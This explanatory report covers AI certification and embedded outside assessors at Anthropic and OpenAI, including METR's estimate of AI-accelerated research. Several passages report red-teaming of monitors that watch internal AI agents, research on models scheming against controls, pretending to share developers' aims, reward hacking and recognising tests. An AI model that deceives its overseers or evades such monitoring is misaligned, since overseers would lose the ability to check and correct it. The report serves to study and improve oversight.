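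Certifiers can reply that the rules are designed to prevent these problems. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. It must calculate audit time by a set method and can't shorten it to win a customer. It must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. ISO presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a way to make certification consistent and credible, and BSI points out that accreditation bodies have assessed its work against international standards. The reply is persuasive if the alternative is a company's own declaration, since a certificate at least means that an outsider looked for failures.

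Accreditation gives less assurance that different auditors would reach the same findings. The certifier has to monitor its auditors through on-site evaluation, reviews of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market, but a client is more likely to complain about an auditor who was too strict than one who was too lenient. NABCB's checklist does not require two teams to audit the same company separately and compare their findings. An accreditation body could arrange this for a few companies a year to measure how much a certificate depends on the auditor.

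### What conformity is worth in law

NABCB's checklist states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The lender could hold a valid certificate and still break US credit law by giving applicants false reasons. In the EU, companies that follow certain officially adopted ("harmonised") standards can be presumed to comply with the AI Act. Dhiman warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, and that treating it as proof of compliance could expose a company to liability.

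Some US states have given AI frameworks a role in a company's legal defence. Colorado's 2024 AI act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A company that sought certification for that defence now has to check what the new statute offers.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. A company that discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback can use the defence without following any framework, so the framework matters less than headlines about a "safe harbour" might suggest. The act also bans only intentional discrimination,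 so a careless error in a credit memo would be more likely to create liability under federal law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply.

The Texas attorney general, who enforces the act, and not NIST or a certifier, would first judge whether the lender had substantially complied when deciding whether to sue. If the case went ahead, a court would decide. Both sides could argue at length about what it means to comply with a profile made up of suggested actions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help the lender because it would show that an outsider had examined its management system, but the attorney general's lawyers would ask to see the scope, the statement of applicability and any open nonconformities. A certificate that covered only the meeting-notes tool would do little to defend the memo system.

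## Outside assessors at frontier AI companies

The lender can pay someone to certify its own management system, but it can't examine the language model that drafts its memos. The supplier has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the training records and most of the test results. Customers and the public therefore rely on whichever outside assessors the supplier lets in. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models, began letting some assessors work inside their companies.

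### What an assessor needs

The assessor and the company first have to agree on a scope, the set of questions the assessor will investigate. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who run them, agreed with OpenAI to investigate four questions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists them: whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A company that helps choose the questions can steer assessors away from its weakest area.

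The assessor then needs access to the right evidence and the skill to interpret it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for people who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company they assess.

Independence is difficult even for an assessor that charges nothing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That makes it less likely to need fees from AI companies, but it also uses free access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage) from several of them. A company that dislikes a finding could deny METR access in the future. People also move between assessors and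 AI companies. During METR's largest assessment of Anthropic, one team member discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

The last requirement is that assessors have the right to publish their findings. Findings that only the company sees may improve its products, but nobody outside the company can rely on them.

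### Testing a model and reviewing a company

Suppose the lender's supplier claims that its model can't carry out a cyberattack alone and that it tests every model before its own staff start using it. An assessor can check the first claim by testing the model, which is Measure work. To check the second, the assessor needs records of when each model was tested and when employees got access to it. This is Govern work, because it checks whether the company follows its own policy.

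Outside tests of models are the older practice. OpenAI has supported them since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including deception, offensive cybersecurity and long autonomous tasks. MEASURE 1.3 allows for independent assessors but doesn't require them.

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They mainly test design effectiveness, because they show whether the monitoring could catch a misbehaving agent. To test operating effectiveness, an assessor would also need the year's alerts and a record of how staff responded to each one.

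METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might act against its intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their unedited written reasoning. Testing only released models would have missed any stronger model that staff were already using.

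### Why queries alone are not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access to a model and argue that an assessor who can only send it questions and read its answers can't do a rigorous audit.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor could do for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Submit invented loan files and count false reasons |
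| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each word | See how close the model came to a different reason |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Search systematically for inputs that produce false reasons |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Check whether the supplier already knew about the problem |

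Queries can miss rare dangerous answers. If an assessor sends 10,000 random requests and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers 20 million requests a day would give 6,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false because models can sometimes recognise tests.

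An assessor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to a request would most increase the probability of a dangerous answer, then try those instead of guessing. The assessor can also briefly retrain the model on a few examples to test whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse.

Companies object that wider access makes theft of the weights more likely, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues propose letting assessors run white-box tests remotely without downloading the weights, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises, with legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors.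 These measures answer much of the objection about theft but don't settle the one about trade secrets, because an assessor who keeps the weights safe may still want to publish something that would help a competitor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit's result can be trusted, since more access alone doesn't show this. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At AAL-4, auditors would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

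The scale would help the lender compare two favourable reports on rival suppliers. One assessor might spend a week reading documents the supplier had selected, another might spend a year examining records chosen at random, and both might report no serious problems. The levels would show this difference, although someone independent would have to confirm that each assessor had met the level it claimed.

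### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to six METR staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

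OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo Research will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Under MEASURE 2.13, companies should evaluate their own tests in much the same way. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

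NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears to give outside researchers much more restricted access than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo Research from determining whether the models can act against users. If so, assessors could report "no evidence of subversion" because OpenAI limited what they could see.

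The companies' rights over publication differ as much as the access they give.

| Assessment | Access | Company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information |
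| METR's new arrangement with Anthropic | Employee-like | Require narrow redactions, but no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed scope for each | Redact confidential information and request delays |

A company's veto over publication harms public knowledge the most, because readers never learn about the reviews it stops, just as job seekers in New York never saw the audits that employers kept private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under such a veto when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. This is reassuring about their report, but it can't show what would have happened to a more critical one.

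Redaction does less harm if assessors can disclose it. METR had the right to state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right with OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Delay matters most when models change quickly. If the lender's supplier replaces its model every three months, a finding that appears after four months concerns a model the lender no longer uses.

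### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed published work from inside a company is about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research could leave less time to find and fix a dangerous model's faults before the next model arrives. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, so Measure covers the speed of progress and Govern covers whether the company acts when it reaches the threshold.

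According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, without payment. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models themselves, and had not asked to, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

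Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's estimates from this index depend heavily on how the data are analyzed.

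| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make about 23 months of progress in a year. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so the range below it is a better guide to how much is unknown. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own index indicates, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

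METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If research sped up from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2, that would mean a rate of about 1.2 without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Such gains may not speed up research equally, because an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results.

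### The August risk report

METR also compared its findings with the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

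METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR suggested that describing the factor as about 2 would have informed readers better than describing it as less than 2. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean well below 2. The lender's 3% limit raises the same problem. Saying only that a figure is "below the limit" is misleading when the uncertainty is much larger than the distance to the limit.

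Someone reading only the public version could not have found this discrepancy. It is the clearest evidence so far that an assessor with access to internal documents can correct a company's public account. In an earlier case, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original and updated reviews with an explanation of how they differed.

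On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused the announcement, but Anthropic now had to explain its position to investors who could read an outsider's estimate.

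### What readers still can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can redo some of the reasoning about benchmarks, but they can't judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's overall conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

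Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so readers have no finding, not even a redacted one. The check would have been among the most useful for an auditor of the Govern function because it would have compared a company's priorities with how it uses its computing power.

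Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster research could increase the risk METR was investigating. But the same reason can justify redacting almost anything informative about research speed, and Anthropic decides when it applies.

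Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification was premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, considers AI companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This would let scientists form their own views, help companies copy one another's safety methods and expose assessors who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies. On Cotra's account, many claims fail the first of the four conditions for auditability, a definite criterion, so better access alone won't make them auditable.

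Anthropic's threshold is closer to a definite criterion, but the result depends on which measure of progress the assessor uses. Nobody has tested whether a second assessor would reach the same finding. Anthropic could let another qualified team analyse the same confidential data separately, under the same secrecy rules, and publish only the two estimates. If one team found a factor of 1.9 and the other 1.2, readers would learn how much the result depended on judgment without seeing any trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants a stronger remedy, in which Congress would subpoena the full assessment.

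### Grades for companies' safety frameworks

Researchers without inside access can grade the safety policies that companies publish. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators and grades from A to F. It suggests applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see one another's reasons and then revise their grades.

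*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) used a finer scale, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance, a gap critics also found in the AI RMF. The percentages depend on the choice of criteria, but a company can use its scores on individual criteria to see what to fix.

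The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, eight experts graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The highest overall grade was a C+.

An average grade can hide disagreement. If four experts give a company an A and four give it an F, the average is a C, the same as if all eight had given it a C. Readers therefore need to see the grades each expert gave before any discussion. Even if the experts all agreed, their grades would be based mainly on what companies publish. A company could earn an A for promising to stop training at a certain threshold and then ignore the promise, and only someone with access to its records could find out.

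### External evaluation under EU rules

The EU goes further than NIST. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". Companies that sign it agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified, independent external evaluators test them too.

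A company can skip the external tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could make it easier to qualify by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. An auditor should therefore read the call and any replies to it.

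Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience of testing models and adequate security. The company has to give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, because it could otherwise train its next model to answer the test questions.

These external tests belong mostly to Measure. For Govern, a company that signs the code reviews its own framework, and whether it has followed that framework, at least once every 12 months. The code does not require an outside check like METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports.

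Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to a model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the US, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

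Unlike METR, the Commission does not need a company's invitation, and a company that refuses it access risks a fine. But the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. If the Commission examined the evidence that Anthropic redacted, the public might get a second opinion on METR's conclusion without seeing the data behind it.
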